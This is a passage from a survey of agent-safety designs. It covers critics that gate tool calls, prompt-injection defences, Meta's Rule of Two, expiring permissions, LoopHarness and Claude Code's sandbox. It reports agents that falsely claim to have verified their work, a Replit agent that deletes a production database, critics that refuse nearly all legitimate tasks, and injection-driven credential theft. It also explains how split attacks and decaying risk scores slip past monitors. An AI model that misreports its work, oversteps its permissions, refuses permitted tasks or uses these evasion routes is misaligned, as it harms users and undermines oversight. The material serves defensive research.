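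The simplest alternative is to have a model review its own work. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write a draft, criticize it and revise it up to four times. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, but hardly at all on math problems, where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of self-review. Some earlier studies had reported gains only because they used the correct answers to tell the model when to stop revising.

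Later results are better for problems whose answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). On logic puzzles where a model can check a proposed solution directly, self-review removed about two-thirds of the errors. On harder question sets, self-review also changed as many as 13% of all answers from right to wrong. More capable models aren't necessarily better at correcting themselves. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models fixed 16.7% of its own errors, while the other two fixed 26.8% and 29.1%.

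### One step of the loop

*DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop among three models: a planner (called the Brain), a critic and a context manager. The context manager records what the agent has established so far and decides whether the task is finished.

1. The planner writes a brief reason and proposes one command. It sees the current record and part of the raw history, namely the first five steps and the most recent ones, up to a total of 25 or 50.
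2. The critic receives the record, the reason and the command. It returns a decision d, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and a confidence κ between 0 and 1.
3. Software runs the command only if d = 1 and κ ≥ 0.7. Otherwise nothing outside the agent changes, and the planner receives the critic's explanation.
4. After a command runs, the context manager reads the result, replaces the old record with a new one and marks the task as "continue" or "success".

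The planner can propose a final answer at any time, but the loop ends only when the context manager marks the task as successful or the agent reaches 1,000 steps.

The critic's job is narrow enough for a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It checks for syntax errors on both research questions and programming tasks. On programming tasks, it also checks for security problems, such as a command that would permanently delete data. On research questions, it also checks for obvious conflicts with the question, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit when the user asked for Celsius, but it is instructed not to reject an action merely because a better approach exists.

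The programming instructions tell the critic to prefer approval when its confidence is below 0.7, but the software blocks any approval with a confidence that low. An action the critic approves under this instruction is therefore stopped. Vohra and colleagues report how many actions were stopped, but not how many of those the critic had approved.

The context manager has to distinguish direct from indirect evidence. In one example from its instructions, the question is about the contents of a BBC script, and the agent finds a fan's transcript. The context manager should label this information "indirect" because the agent hasn't read the script itself. It should accept an answer only when the agent has direct evidence for every requirement in the question. The record is supposed to leave out the planner's unverified reasoning. But the context manager receives the planner's stated reason along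 with each result, so it relies on the model's judgment to keep that reasoning out.

### Results with three planners

Vohra and colleagues compared DeReAct with an ordinary ReAct agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching, using tools and reasoning. SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix real problems reported on GitHub, and 489 of its 500 problems were usable. The three planners were Qwen3-Coder-480B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in increasing order of ability. Each agent attempted every task three times. The planner's instructions were the same in every version.

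The table gives the average task completion rate for a single attempt, including versions with only one of the two added models.

| Benchmark and planner | ReAct | Critic only | Context manager only | DeReAct (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Qwen3-Coder | 34.9% | 35.6% | 39.8% | 41.4% |
| GAIA, Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | 51.5% | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| GAIA, Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3-Coder | 37.0% | 43.6% | 33.5% | 44.0% |
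| SWE-bench, Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 51.3% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| SWE-bench, Opus 4.5 | 65.9% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |

DeReAct helped the weakest planner, Qwen3-Coder, the most, raising its score by 6.5 points on GAIA (p = 0.010) and 7.0 on SWE-bench (p < 0.001). Sonnet's 5.2-point gain on SWE-bench was also statistically significant, but its 4.2-point gain on GAIA was not (p = 0.17). Opus gained 1.0 point on GAIA and lost 0.3 on SWE-bench, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.5 is a year old, so the best current planners would probably gain little on these two benchmarks.

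The two added models helped most on different benchmarks. On GAIA, most of the gain came from the context manager. With Qwen3-Coder as planner, it rejected 93% of proposed final answers, and adding the critic made only a small further difference. On SWE-bench with the same planner, the critic accounted for nearly all of the gain. Working alone, the critic rejected about a third of Qwen3-Coder's commands. In the full system, it rejected only about 2% of commands from Sonnet or Opus, which seldom write faulty ones.

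The context manager's contribution is harder to interpret because it combines several changes that Vohra and colleagues didn't test separately. The manager keeps the record, can refuse a final answer, and replaces the planner's full history with a shortened one.

### When a gate makes the agent worse

A gate can intervene often without being useful. On SWE-bench, the context manager working without the critic rejected about 93% of Qwen3-Coder's final answers, yet the completion rate fell by 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 100 of these runs and rated the context manager's record of the work good in only 28% of them. (The paper's text gives 37%, which is the figure for the full system.) There was reason to doubt Qwen3-Coder's claims to be finished, since it had run suitable tests in fewer than 5% of its ordinary ReAct runs, but a context manager that misrecords the state of the work can't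 help the planner finish it.

Pairing a strong planner with a weak context manager also did harm. With Opus as planner and Haiku as context manager, DeReAct scored 4.7 points below ReAct on SWE-bench at first. Vohra and colleagues then made three changes:

- Instructions that required the context manager to see passing tests before accepting a fix reduced the loss to 1.8 points.
- Letting the planner see 50 steps of history instead of 25 reduced it to 1.1.
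- Using Opus as the context manager too reduced it to 0.3.

On GAIA, the context manager's ability mattered more. With Haiku in that role and 50 steps of history, the agent scored 5.0 points below ReAct (p = 0.021), while with Opus it scored 1.0 point above. A strong planner may therefore need a context manager about as capable as itself, which would remove much of the saving from using a small model.

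Vohra and colleagues also say that the critic lowered Opus's score on GAIA by 2.2 points when it worked alone. That seems doubtful, because the critic rejected only about one action in a thousand in those runs and the difference is smaller than the standard error of either score.

Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) tried to measure how often a critic spoils good work. In *Reinforced Agent*, an earlier design from Apple, a second model reviewed each of GPT-4o's tool calls before it ran. They report that the best reviewer corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct responses, and describe the benefit as about three times the risk. But GPT-4o was already right about nine times in ten, so at those rates the reviewer would fix about four calls in every 100 and spoil about ten. Accuracy should therefore have dropped. Since it rose slightly, the two percentages must measure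 something other than what the paper describes.

In the same study, the reviewer at first kept rejecting valid calls because they contained no results, which a call can't have before it runs. Pointing this out to the reviewer reduced needless rounds of review from 23% of cases to 8%. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, review raised the average completion rate from 48.7% to 55.8%. All of that gain came from telecom tasks, while scores for airline and retail tasks fell slightly.

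### Better-supported answers and their cost

With DeReAct, more of Opus's answers had evidence behind them, but Opus wasn't right more often. Opus 4.7 read the GAIA runs without knowing which answers were correct, and found complete evidence for 69.7% of DeReAct's answers and 61.3% of ReAct's. The share of runs in which the agent admitted to guessing fell from 21.0% to 15.1%. On SWE-bench, where Opus usually ran suitable tests even with ReAct, the share of runs with such tests rose only from 78.2% to 80.8%.

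Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since the judge looked for much the same things that the context manager was told to demand. But it helps explain why refusing unsupported answers didn't raise the score, since GAIA gives full credit for a lucky guess. Vohra and colleagues looked at runs where the context manager refused an answer and DeReAct then failed the task. ReAct solved 15.6% of the same cases (roughly 14), but only a fifth of those successes rested on complete evidence. The numbers are small, but they suggest that DeReAct gave up some correct guesses.

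Good evidence is useful to someone who plans to check the answer, even if the answer is wrong. But the share of wrong answers with apparently complete evidence also rose, from 29.8% to 44.6%, and such answers may be harder to spot.

Extra checking is expensive when there is no clear sign that a task is complete. With Opus on GAIA, DeReAct cost an average of $4.85 per run, about 2.9 times ReAct's $1.70. The relative increase was far larger for the weaker planners, from $0.57 to $5.08 with Sonnet and from $0.02 to $3.67 with Qwen3-Coder. A minority of very long runs, some of which reached the 1,000-step limit, raised these averages. On SWE-bench, where tests show whether a fix works, DeReAct and ReAct both cost $3.94 per run with Opus.

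The weaker planners gained most from DeReAct, but on GAIA, replacing them with a stronger model would have cost less and worked better. A plain ReAct agent with Opus completed 61.6% of the tasks, compared with 41.4% for DeReAct with Qwen3-Coder, at less than half the cost. DeReAct's critic and context manager were Claude models in every test, so an organization that chose an open-weight planner to keep its data on its own computers would still send data to an outside company with this setup.

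The cost estimates use list prices and leave out the caching discount for text that a model has already processed. This discount would favor ReAct over DeReAct, because ReAct only adds to its history, while DeReAct changes its record at every step.

### Deciding when a task is finished

Other studies also suggest that a planner shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has completed its task. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that an agent running the model Kimi K3 failed. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in every report it claimed to have verified all the requirements.

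*StructAgent* (2026) describes a design in which a separate auditor checks whether a task is complete. In one task, the agent had to fill 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three annual conferences over seven years. It claimed to be done after filling in eight. The auditor inspected the spreadsheet, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 cities were entered. An agent without the auditor left many cells blank and put a search query in one of them.

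When a task has a countable goal, ordinary software can do this check. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, gave agents tasks such as finding N items of a certain kind in a code repository. If D is the set of distinct items the agent has submitted, and V(x) = 1 when the checking software accepts item x, the task is complete only when

|{x ∈ D : V(x) = 1}| ≥ N

Repeated or invalid items don't count toward N. Cai and colleagues compared an ordinary loop with one that didn't let the agent stop before it reached N. They also tested a loop that tracked progress, for example by filtering out duplicates and moving the agent on to search results it hadn't seen.

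Blocking early stopping keeps an agent working but doesn't show it what remains, so it can spend its remaining steps repeating itself. In a second set of tasks, which required small edits and data checks, the loop that tracked unfinished items completed 25% to 50% of the tasks in the settings that Cai and colleagues highlight. The ordinary loop and the one that only blocked early stopping completed none in those settings. On the search tasks, tracking progress raised GPT-5.4's completion rate from 30.6% to 69.4% in one setup.

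DeReAct's record may help for the same reason, even without any power to refuse an answer. Its context manager's task is harder, though, because most GAIA questions have no count that software can check. The judge rated DeReAct's decisions about final answers as poor in 16% to 32% of GAIA cases. On SWE-bench with Opus as planner, where test results were available, the figure was 8% or lower.

### No attacks in the tests

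Vohra and colleagues tested no attacks, so their results are evidence about reliability, not security. The critic's programming instructions tell it to reject malicious code and attempts to steal data, but the researchers didn't test whether it would by planting instructions in DeReAct's web pages or code repositories. The evaluation also excluded agents whose actions have real-world effects.

DeReAct's design gives little reason to expect strong protection. Its critic lacks the isolation that critics have in Chrome and PlanGuard, because a context manager reads every tool result and writes the record that both the planner and the critic rely on. Text planted in a web page could therefore influence all three models. A false statement on a page the agent has read would also count as evidence from the environment, because the record shows what the agent has seen but not who wrote it.

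### Sending feedback to the planner

When DeReAct's critic rejects a command, the planner gets an explanation and can try something else. Security tools that look for attacks often stop the whole task instead, which also abandons the user's legitimate request. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, January 2026) proposed warning the agent about an unsafe tool call and letting it continue the task. It reported that this reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raised completion of users' tasks by about 10% under prompt injection.

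A June 2026 study went further by training a model to say what the planner should change. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, call their system TRIAD and its critic Tri-Guard. Before each tool call, Tri-Guard reads the user's request, the history and the proposed action, and then chooses one of three responses:

- "Proceed" lets the call run.
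- "Update" sends the planner an explanation of the problem and asks for a new plan, which Tri-Guard then checks.
- "Refuse" ends the task, and is meant for requests that are harmful in themselves.

The planner can revise a step up to three times. If Tri-Guard still hasn't approved the action, the run ends. In tests, 93% of requests for a new plan led to a final decision after one revision.

Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on examples of agents doing ordinary tasks, following planted instructions and carrying out harmful requests. GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations for these examples. The researchers tested TRIAD with four planners on Agent Security Bench, which pairs 51 user tasks with 40 attacker instructions. The average attack success rate fell from 74.45% to 10.42%, and the average task completion rate under attack rose from 28.45% to 68.60%. These averages include attacks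 in the user's own message. For indirect prompt injection alone, attack success fell from 69.0% to 7.8% and task completion rose from 41.5% to 72.7%.

Sun and colleagues put different critics into the same loop, with Qwen3-32B as the planner, and tested each under indirect prompt injection. The table shows the results.

| Critic | Attack success | Task completion | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
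| ToolSafe's critic | 4.2% | 0.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B without the training | 4.8% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Tri-Guard | 6.1% | 61.6% | 13.9% |

All three critics stopped most attacks, but only Tri-Guard let the agent finish much of its work. The other two led the agent to refuse nearly everything, so the ability to send feedback was evidently not enough to keep the agent working. Training made Tri-Guard slightly worse at stopping attacks but far better at preserving the user's task.

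The improvement was large partly because the planted text also included instructions not to use the tools needed for the user's task, so an undefended agent that obeyed could hardly finish. GPT-5.1 resisted injection better, so it had less room to improve. Attack success fell from 27.4% to 11.4%, while task completion rose only from 70.4% to 72.8%. TRIAD also increased the average time per step with Qwen3-32B from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds.

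Sun and colleagues used fixed attack wordings rather than adaptive attacks. Tri-Guard reads the same planted text as the planner, and that text stays in the planner's context after a revision, where it could affect later steps.

Because the table compares different critics, it doesn't isolate the value of the explanation. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) tested that more directly. Its deterministic gate checks each tool call against written rules, such as a requirement that a customer confirm an exchange. One version of the gate told a blocked agent only that its call had not run, while the other also named the broken rule and gave a hint about what to do.

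On customer-service tasks with five Qwen models, agents that received an explanation later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the blocked actions, compared with 5.5% for those that received only a refusal (p = 0.02). They also made fewer blocked calls (719 versus 983). The completion rate for whole tasks was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations, but the difference between the last two could be chance (p = 0.13).

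The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 71.2% of tasks with explanations and 75.9% with bare refusals. The explanations probably didn't cause the difference. The model completed 43 tasks only with bare refusals, and in 35 of these, the agent in the version with explanations had no calls blocked, so it never received an explanation.

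## Limiting an agent's powers and running time: the Agents Rule of Two and loop budgets

The critics in Chrome, PlanGuard and TRIAD judge an agent's actions one at a time, and they will sometimes be wrong. Bounded autonomy limits the damage from their mistakes. Developers can restrict which powers an agent holds at once, how many actions it takes and how long its permissions last.

### At most two of three properties

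Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline for developers from October of that year, names three properties that an agent can have:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state, for example by deleting a file or making a payment, or communicate externally.

An agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, a person has to approve its actions, or the developers need another reliable way to check them.

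The rule builds on the "lethal trifecta", a warning from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally can let an attacker steal the data. The trifecta covers only theft, not attacks that do harm without sending anything out, such as a planted instruction to delete the user's files. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison reviewed the rule and welcomed its addition of state changes, which covers such attacks.

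The rule works even if nobody detects the attack. Meta illustrates this with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that reads a user's inbox and answers messages. A spam email tells it to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it. The table shows three ways to do that, along with Meta's other examples.

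| Agent | Keeps | Gives up | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email-Bot, trusted senders only | B, C | A | It reads only emails from people such as close friends |
| Email-Bot, test version | A, C | B | It runs in a test environment without sensitive data |
| Email-Bot, restricted sending | A, B | C | It emails only trusted recipients, unless a person has checked the draft |
| Travel assistant | A, B | C | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
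| Web research assistant | A, C | B | Its browser has no saved logins, and it gets little private information beyond the request |
| Internal coding agent | B, C | A | Software filters data by who wrote it, and people correct the filter's false alarms |

Some of these agents restrict a property rather than give it up. The travel assistant still books hotels and the third Email-Bot still sends mail, so both keep a limited form of property C. The coding agent's filter is a provenance check, so it is only as reliable as the records of who wrote what. The test version of Email-Bot gives up property B completely, but it isn't much use as an email assistant without access to the user's email.

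An agent can also change its pair of properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, it searches the internet first, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because any planted text stays in the agent's context. For the same reason, the agent would presumably also have to lose the power to change those systems, although Meta mentions only communication.

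### What an agent can still do with two

Meta's original diagram labeled the combination of A and C "safe". Willison objected that an agent with untrustworthy input and the power to change state can do harm even without access to private data. The disagreement is partly about property B, which covers sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent without it should be able to change only things that matter little to its user. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk".

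That is a fairer label, because every pair leaves some risk. Planted text could make the web research assistant submit spam through online forms. An agent with A and B could give its user a false answer that the user might act on. An agent with B and C could delete the wrong records by mistake, even without an attacker. Meta lists spam, misinformation and agents' mistakes among the problems the rule doesn't solve. It also presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle that a program should have only the access it needs.

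How well a per-session limit works also depends on what the agent carries over from earlier sessions. In Maloyan and Namiot's health-check example, a stranger's email became a note that the agent used days later. Starting with a fresh context gives no protection if the agent then loads such a note, because the new session would have property A. The software could detect this only if it had recorded the note's source.

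People often want an agent with all three properties. A good email assistant reads messages from strangers, knows what is in the inbox and sends replies. Under the rule, it can do all this only with supervision, which usually means the approval requests that Prudentia tries to reduce. To keep people from approving by reflex, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests using fixed rules to block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones. People would then see only the remaining actions, though someone would still have to decide which actions are low-risk.

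Meta acknowledges that users may blindly confirm warnings, and that asking a person is impractical for some agents that run in the background. It hopes other AI systems can eventually do some of the supervising. That would make the rule easier to follow, but it would also replace a fixed limit with a model's judgment, which the rule was meant to avoid relying on.

Meta reports no tests of the rule, and the argument for it rests mostly on the weaknesses of the alternatives. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, automated attacks broke most of 12 published defenses, and human attackers defeated all 12. The human attackers were 500 participants in an online competition with a $20,000 prize fund. Willison concluded that Meta's rule was the best practical advice available while no defense could reliably detect injections. The rule is useful for deciding what to build, but much less useful for running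 an agent that needs all three properties.

### Permissions that expire

An agent's permissions can also run out. *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such limits into a harness, the software that runs the loop around a model. The harness sorts tools into five tiers by risk: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. When a session starts, it issues a token for each tool the agent may use. Each token has an expiry time, a maximum number of calls and a cryptographic signature. A call goes through only if its token is still valid, and each successful call uses up one of the allowed calls. These tokens resemble Hardy's capabilities, since holding one gives the agent permission.

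The software also sets a ceiling on the tool tiers the agent can use. If a separate judge model flags an action as unsafe, the ceiling drops by one step. The agent loses destructive tools first, then network tools, and eventually everything except reading. After a run of safe actions (five in Lin and colleagues' example), the ceiling rises by one step. Fixed rules enforce the ceiling, but when it moves usually depends on a model's judgment.

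SafeHarness also filters incoming text and can restore an earlier saved state after an attack. Lin and colleagues tested the full system on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of risky situations with simulated tools. With a ReAct agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode, the attack success rate fell from 49.2% to 26.4%. Adding only a safety policy to the agent's instructions reduced it to 38.7%. These figures don't show how much of the full system's effect came from expiring permissions and how much from the filters and judges. Lin and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapted to the defense.

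### Why limits that reset can fail

Many agents now work unattended for long periods. Given a goal, an agent repeatedly looks for work in places such as bug trackers and message feeds, does the work, saves notes and decides whether to continue. Each iteration can contain one or more complete runs of the ReAct loop. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out that safeguards usually reset with each run. Call budgets refill, expired permissions return and the software discards earlier warnings. But the agent's notes and unfinished work carry over, so an attacker keeps the progress made in earlier runs.

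A simple calculation shows how small risks could add up. If a safeguard fails with probability ε in each iteration, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N iterations is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

If failures were independent, a safeguard that works 95% of the time would have a 51% chance of failing at least once in 14 iterations. But failures often aren't independent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed rule that blocks an attack once will block the same attack every time.

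Their main theorem avoids that assumption. It concerns an attack split across several runs, each of which looks harmless. If the evidence available to a monitor shows the same patterns with the same probabilities in attacks and in legitimate work, the monitor must raise alarms equally often in both. To catch 90% of the attacks, it would have to raise a false alarm in at least 90% of the legitimate cases. A more capable monitor can't do better, because nothing in the evidence distinguishes the two.

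This is correct, but it doesn't follow from resetting alone. A monitor that stored every earlier run would have the same limit if those runs contained no distinguishing evidence. It would need information from elsewhere, such as a record showing that someone had already rejected the job. Wu and colleagues say this, and don't claim that the split attack in their tests meets the theorem's conditions.

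Their result on fading warnings has more direct consequences for design. Many systems could keep a risk score between runs and let it decline over time, so that one false alarm doesn't restrict the agent forever. Let rᵢ be the risk found in iteration i and γ the share of the old score that carries over:

Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γΞᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the software blocks a sensitive action while the score Ξ is at least 0.5, an early warning sets Ξ to 0.8, and γ is 0.7. The score falls to 0.56 after one quiet iteration, which keeps the block in place, and to 0.39 after a second, which lifts it. The wait depends only on these settings, so it is the same whether the agent runs for ten iterations or 10,000. SafeHarness's ceiling seems to have a similar weakness, because it rises again after a few safe actions.

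### Budgets that last for the whole job

Wu and colleagues designed LoopHarness to keep its limits for the whole job. It runs outside an ordinary harness, in their tests one modeled on SafeHarness. The inner harness still issues expiring tokens with call budgets for each run. The outer software adds several limits that survive from one run to the next:

- **A risk score that can stop declining.** Once a fixed rule finds a violation, such as a forged source or altered memory, γ becomes 1 and the score never falls again.
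- **A ceiling on tools.** The agent loses tiers of tools as the score rises, and gets them back only if the score falls.
- **A budget for suspicious actions.** The software counts irreversible actions that break its authorization rules or have evidence of an attack behind them. When the count reaches the budget B, the job stops and the operator takes over.
- **A limit on repeats.** The agent can't carry out a finished job again when the operator asked for it once.

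LoopHarness also checks new work before accepting it, protects the agent's memory against tampering and uses a separate model to compare the agent's claims with what its tools did.

Wu and colleagues excluded ordinary authorized actions from the budget B because a long series of legitimate actions would otherwise look like an agent out of control. An agent that misunderstood its goal could therefore take many harmful actions within its permissions before anything stopped it.

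For unauthorized irreversible actions, Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number over the whole job is at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ

Here m is the maximum number of irreversible actions the agent can take in one iteration. The first part, B + m − 1, covers actions that the fixed rules flag as unauthorized. The software stops the job when the count of these actions reaches B, but up to m − 1 more may go through before it checks the count. The second part covers actions that the rules wrongly accept. It depends on δ, the minimum probability that the separate check catches an iteration containing such an action. With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is eight actions, however long the agent runs.

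The first part doesn't depend on any model behaving well. The strength of the second part depends on δ, which Wu and colleagues assume is above zero but don't measure. The operator didn't intend the actions in the second group, but the written permissions allow them. The best remedy is to write narrower permissions.

### What the loop tests found

In the main test, Wu and colleagues built jobs of ten iterations each from 200 harmless Agent-SafetyBench tasks. They introduced five kinds of violation, such as repeating a finished task or reviving a rejected one with an old authorization. Of the 1,000 attacks, 976 succeeded with the inner harness alone and one succeeded with LoopHarness. On matching jobs without an attack, the agent completed the target task 96.9% of the time with LoopHarness and 97.3% with the inner harness alone.

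The contrast is less dramatic than it looks because the inner harness had almost no way to stop the attacks. They contained no malicious text, and most were visible only in records that it didn't keep. Its 97.6% is therefore close to the rate at which the agent completed ordinary tasks. Each attack also matched a particular part of LoopHarness, and removing a part let through nearly all the attacks that matched it. The test confirms that the parts work as intended, but it can't show how often real attackers would try such attacks.

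A test with more conventional attacks gives a better idea of the added risk. The attacker tried to get a secret marker into an irreversible tool call. With the inner harness alone, 2.9% of attacks succeeded within five iterations and 6.2% within ten. The figure was still 6.2% with 20 iterations, so the risk didn't keep compounding as the simple formula predicts. None of the 485 attacks at each length succeeded against LoopHarness. It also stopped 18 kinds of adaptive attack that varied their timing, wording and route.

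Wu and colleagues tested the risk score separately by placing one, two or four quiet iterations between a warning and the sensitive action. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| How the software treats the earlier warning | One quiet iteration | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets it after each iteration | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Lets the score decline | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Keeps the score fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

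The declining score failed after exactly two quiet iterations, as the formula predicts. But if the score stays fixed, anyone able to trigger a violation could shut the agent down. When the attacker's only aim was to trigger the permanent restriction, LoopHarness didn't complete all the tasks in any job, while the inner harness alone did so in every job. Wu and colleagues say operators need a secure way to lift restrictions, which the tested version didn't have. They also warn that stopping and calling for help is useful only if someone is there to respond.

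All these tests used simulated tools, one arrangement of models and one run of each experiment. They are good evidence for keeping some limits across iterations, but they don't reliably show how well this system would protect a working business.

### What OWASP and public bodies recommend

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for AI agents in December 2025. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list introduces the principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege, since an agent might need access to a database without needing to decide alone when to delete records.

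*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide presentation by one of the project's leaders, gives more specific advice on applying the principle. It recommends that developers restrict each agent's tools, run the agent in a sandbox and require approval for individual actions. It also recommends tying the agent's credentials to a particular workflow, repeatedly checking that the agent is still authorized, and using rate limits to contain the damage when something goes wrong. The slides don't specify how many calls an agent should be allowed or how soon its credentials should expire.

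NIST, the US standards agency, hosts the presentation on its website, but the advice is OWASP's. Sotiropoulos lists NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) among the organizations that took part in the public consultation, and a NIST researcher sat on the expert review board, but their involvement doesn't make the list official policy. David C's article for the NCSC does give similar advice.

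The evidence in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) consists largely of incidents. In one, EchoLeak, hidden instructions turned an AI assistant into a means of stealing data. In another, an agent on the coding platform Replit went wrong without an attacker. Sotiropoulos describes it as inventing a maintenance task and deleting a production database. These cases are good reasons to limit agents' powers, but they don't measure how many incidents the recommended limits would prevent or how much useful work the limits would block.

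The Replit case also shows how least agency differs from the Rule of Two. An agent that can access and change a database has only properties B and C, so Meta's rule would let it work unsupervised, but OWASP's advice would require approval before it deleted anything.

However, OWASP's list of risks has a separate entry for human approval. Sotiropoulos and colleagues warn that an agent's confident explanations can persuade people to approve harmful actions. In an example from the slides, a poisoned entry in an assistant's memory influences its check of a supplier payment. The assistant reports that the payment meets company policy, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment.

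## Sandboxes and permission prompts: Claude Code and the 2026 test incidents

Many of the designs described so far fall back on a person's approval, and their tests usually assumed that the person would decide correctly. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve nearly all such requests. In a controlled test, people approved most of the dangerous ones too. Anthropic has since moved many of these decisions to a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach, and to a model that judges the agent's actions.

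### What Claude Code asks

Claude Code runs on the developer's computer, where it can use their files, network connection and shell (a program that carries out typed commands). If it also reads web pages, it has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so it needs supervision of some kind.

When Claude Code launched, the user provided that supervision. The agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run most commands or use the network. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now calls this Manual mode. Users can also write rules that allow particular commands, and Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a "don't ask again" option on the prompts. A rule like this covers every later use of a command, whereas an endorsement in Prudentia applies to one piece of data.

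### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one request after another tend to pay less attention to each, an effect called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that it appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they examine plans more closely. But users might also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

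A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for coding sessions. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught six that the classifier missed. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

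The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Without an automatic check, these users would often have no check at all.

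### How experience changes supervision

Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined how often users let Claude Code work without approving each action. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, as the rate rose from 5% to about 9%.

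Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes off track instead of approving each step. The Decoder puts more weight on how small the increase in interruptions was. Both readings fit the figures, which don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

Someone also has to be watching in order to step in. The agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before returning to the user, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic expects supervision like this to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

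### Isolating files and the network

A sandbox lets the agent work freely within fixed limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced one for Claude Code in October 2025, with two kinds of isolation:

- **File isolation** lets commands change files only in the project's directory.
- **Network isolation** sends all traffic through a separate program outside the sandbox, which allows connections only to approved sites and asks the user about new ones.

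The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any script or program that a command starts. File and network isolation depend on each other. A hijacked agent could send the user's private keys to an attacker if the network were open, and it could alter the system to escape the network limits if it had open access to files.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. It is also a deterministic defense that works even when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 attempts with that prompt, Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address. A classifier that judges actions by what the user wants is little help against this attack, because the employee typed the request. Blocking the connection or keeping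 the credentials out of Claude's reach would have stopped it.

A hijacked agent in a sandbox can still damage the project it is working on, and approving a site permits everything a program can do there. Anthropic's 2025 statement that sandboxing leaves a successful prompt injection "fully isolated" is therefore too strong. Anthropic learned of the problem with approved sites from an outside report of a data leak in Cowork, its agent for office work, and has since fixed that flaw.

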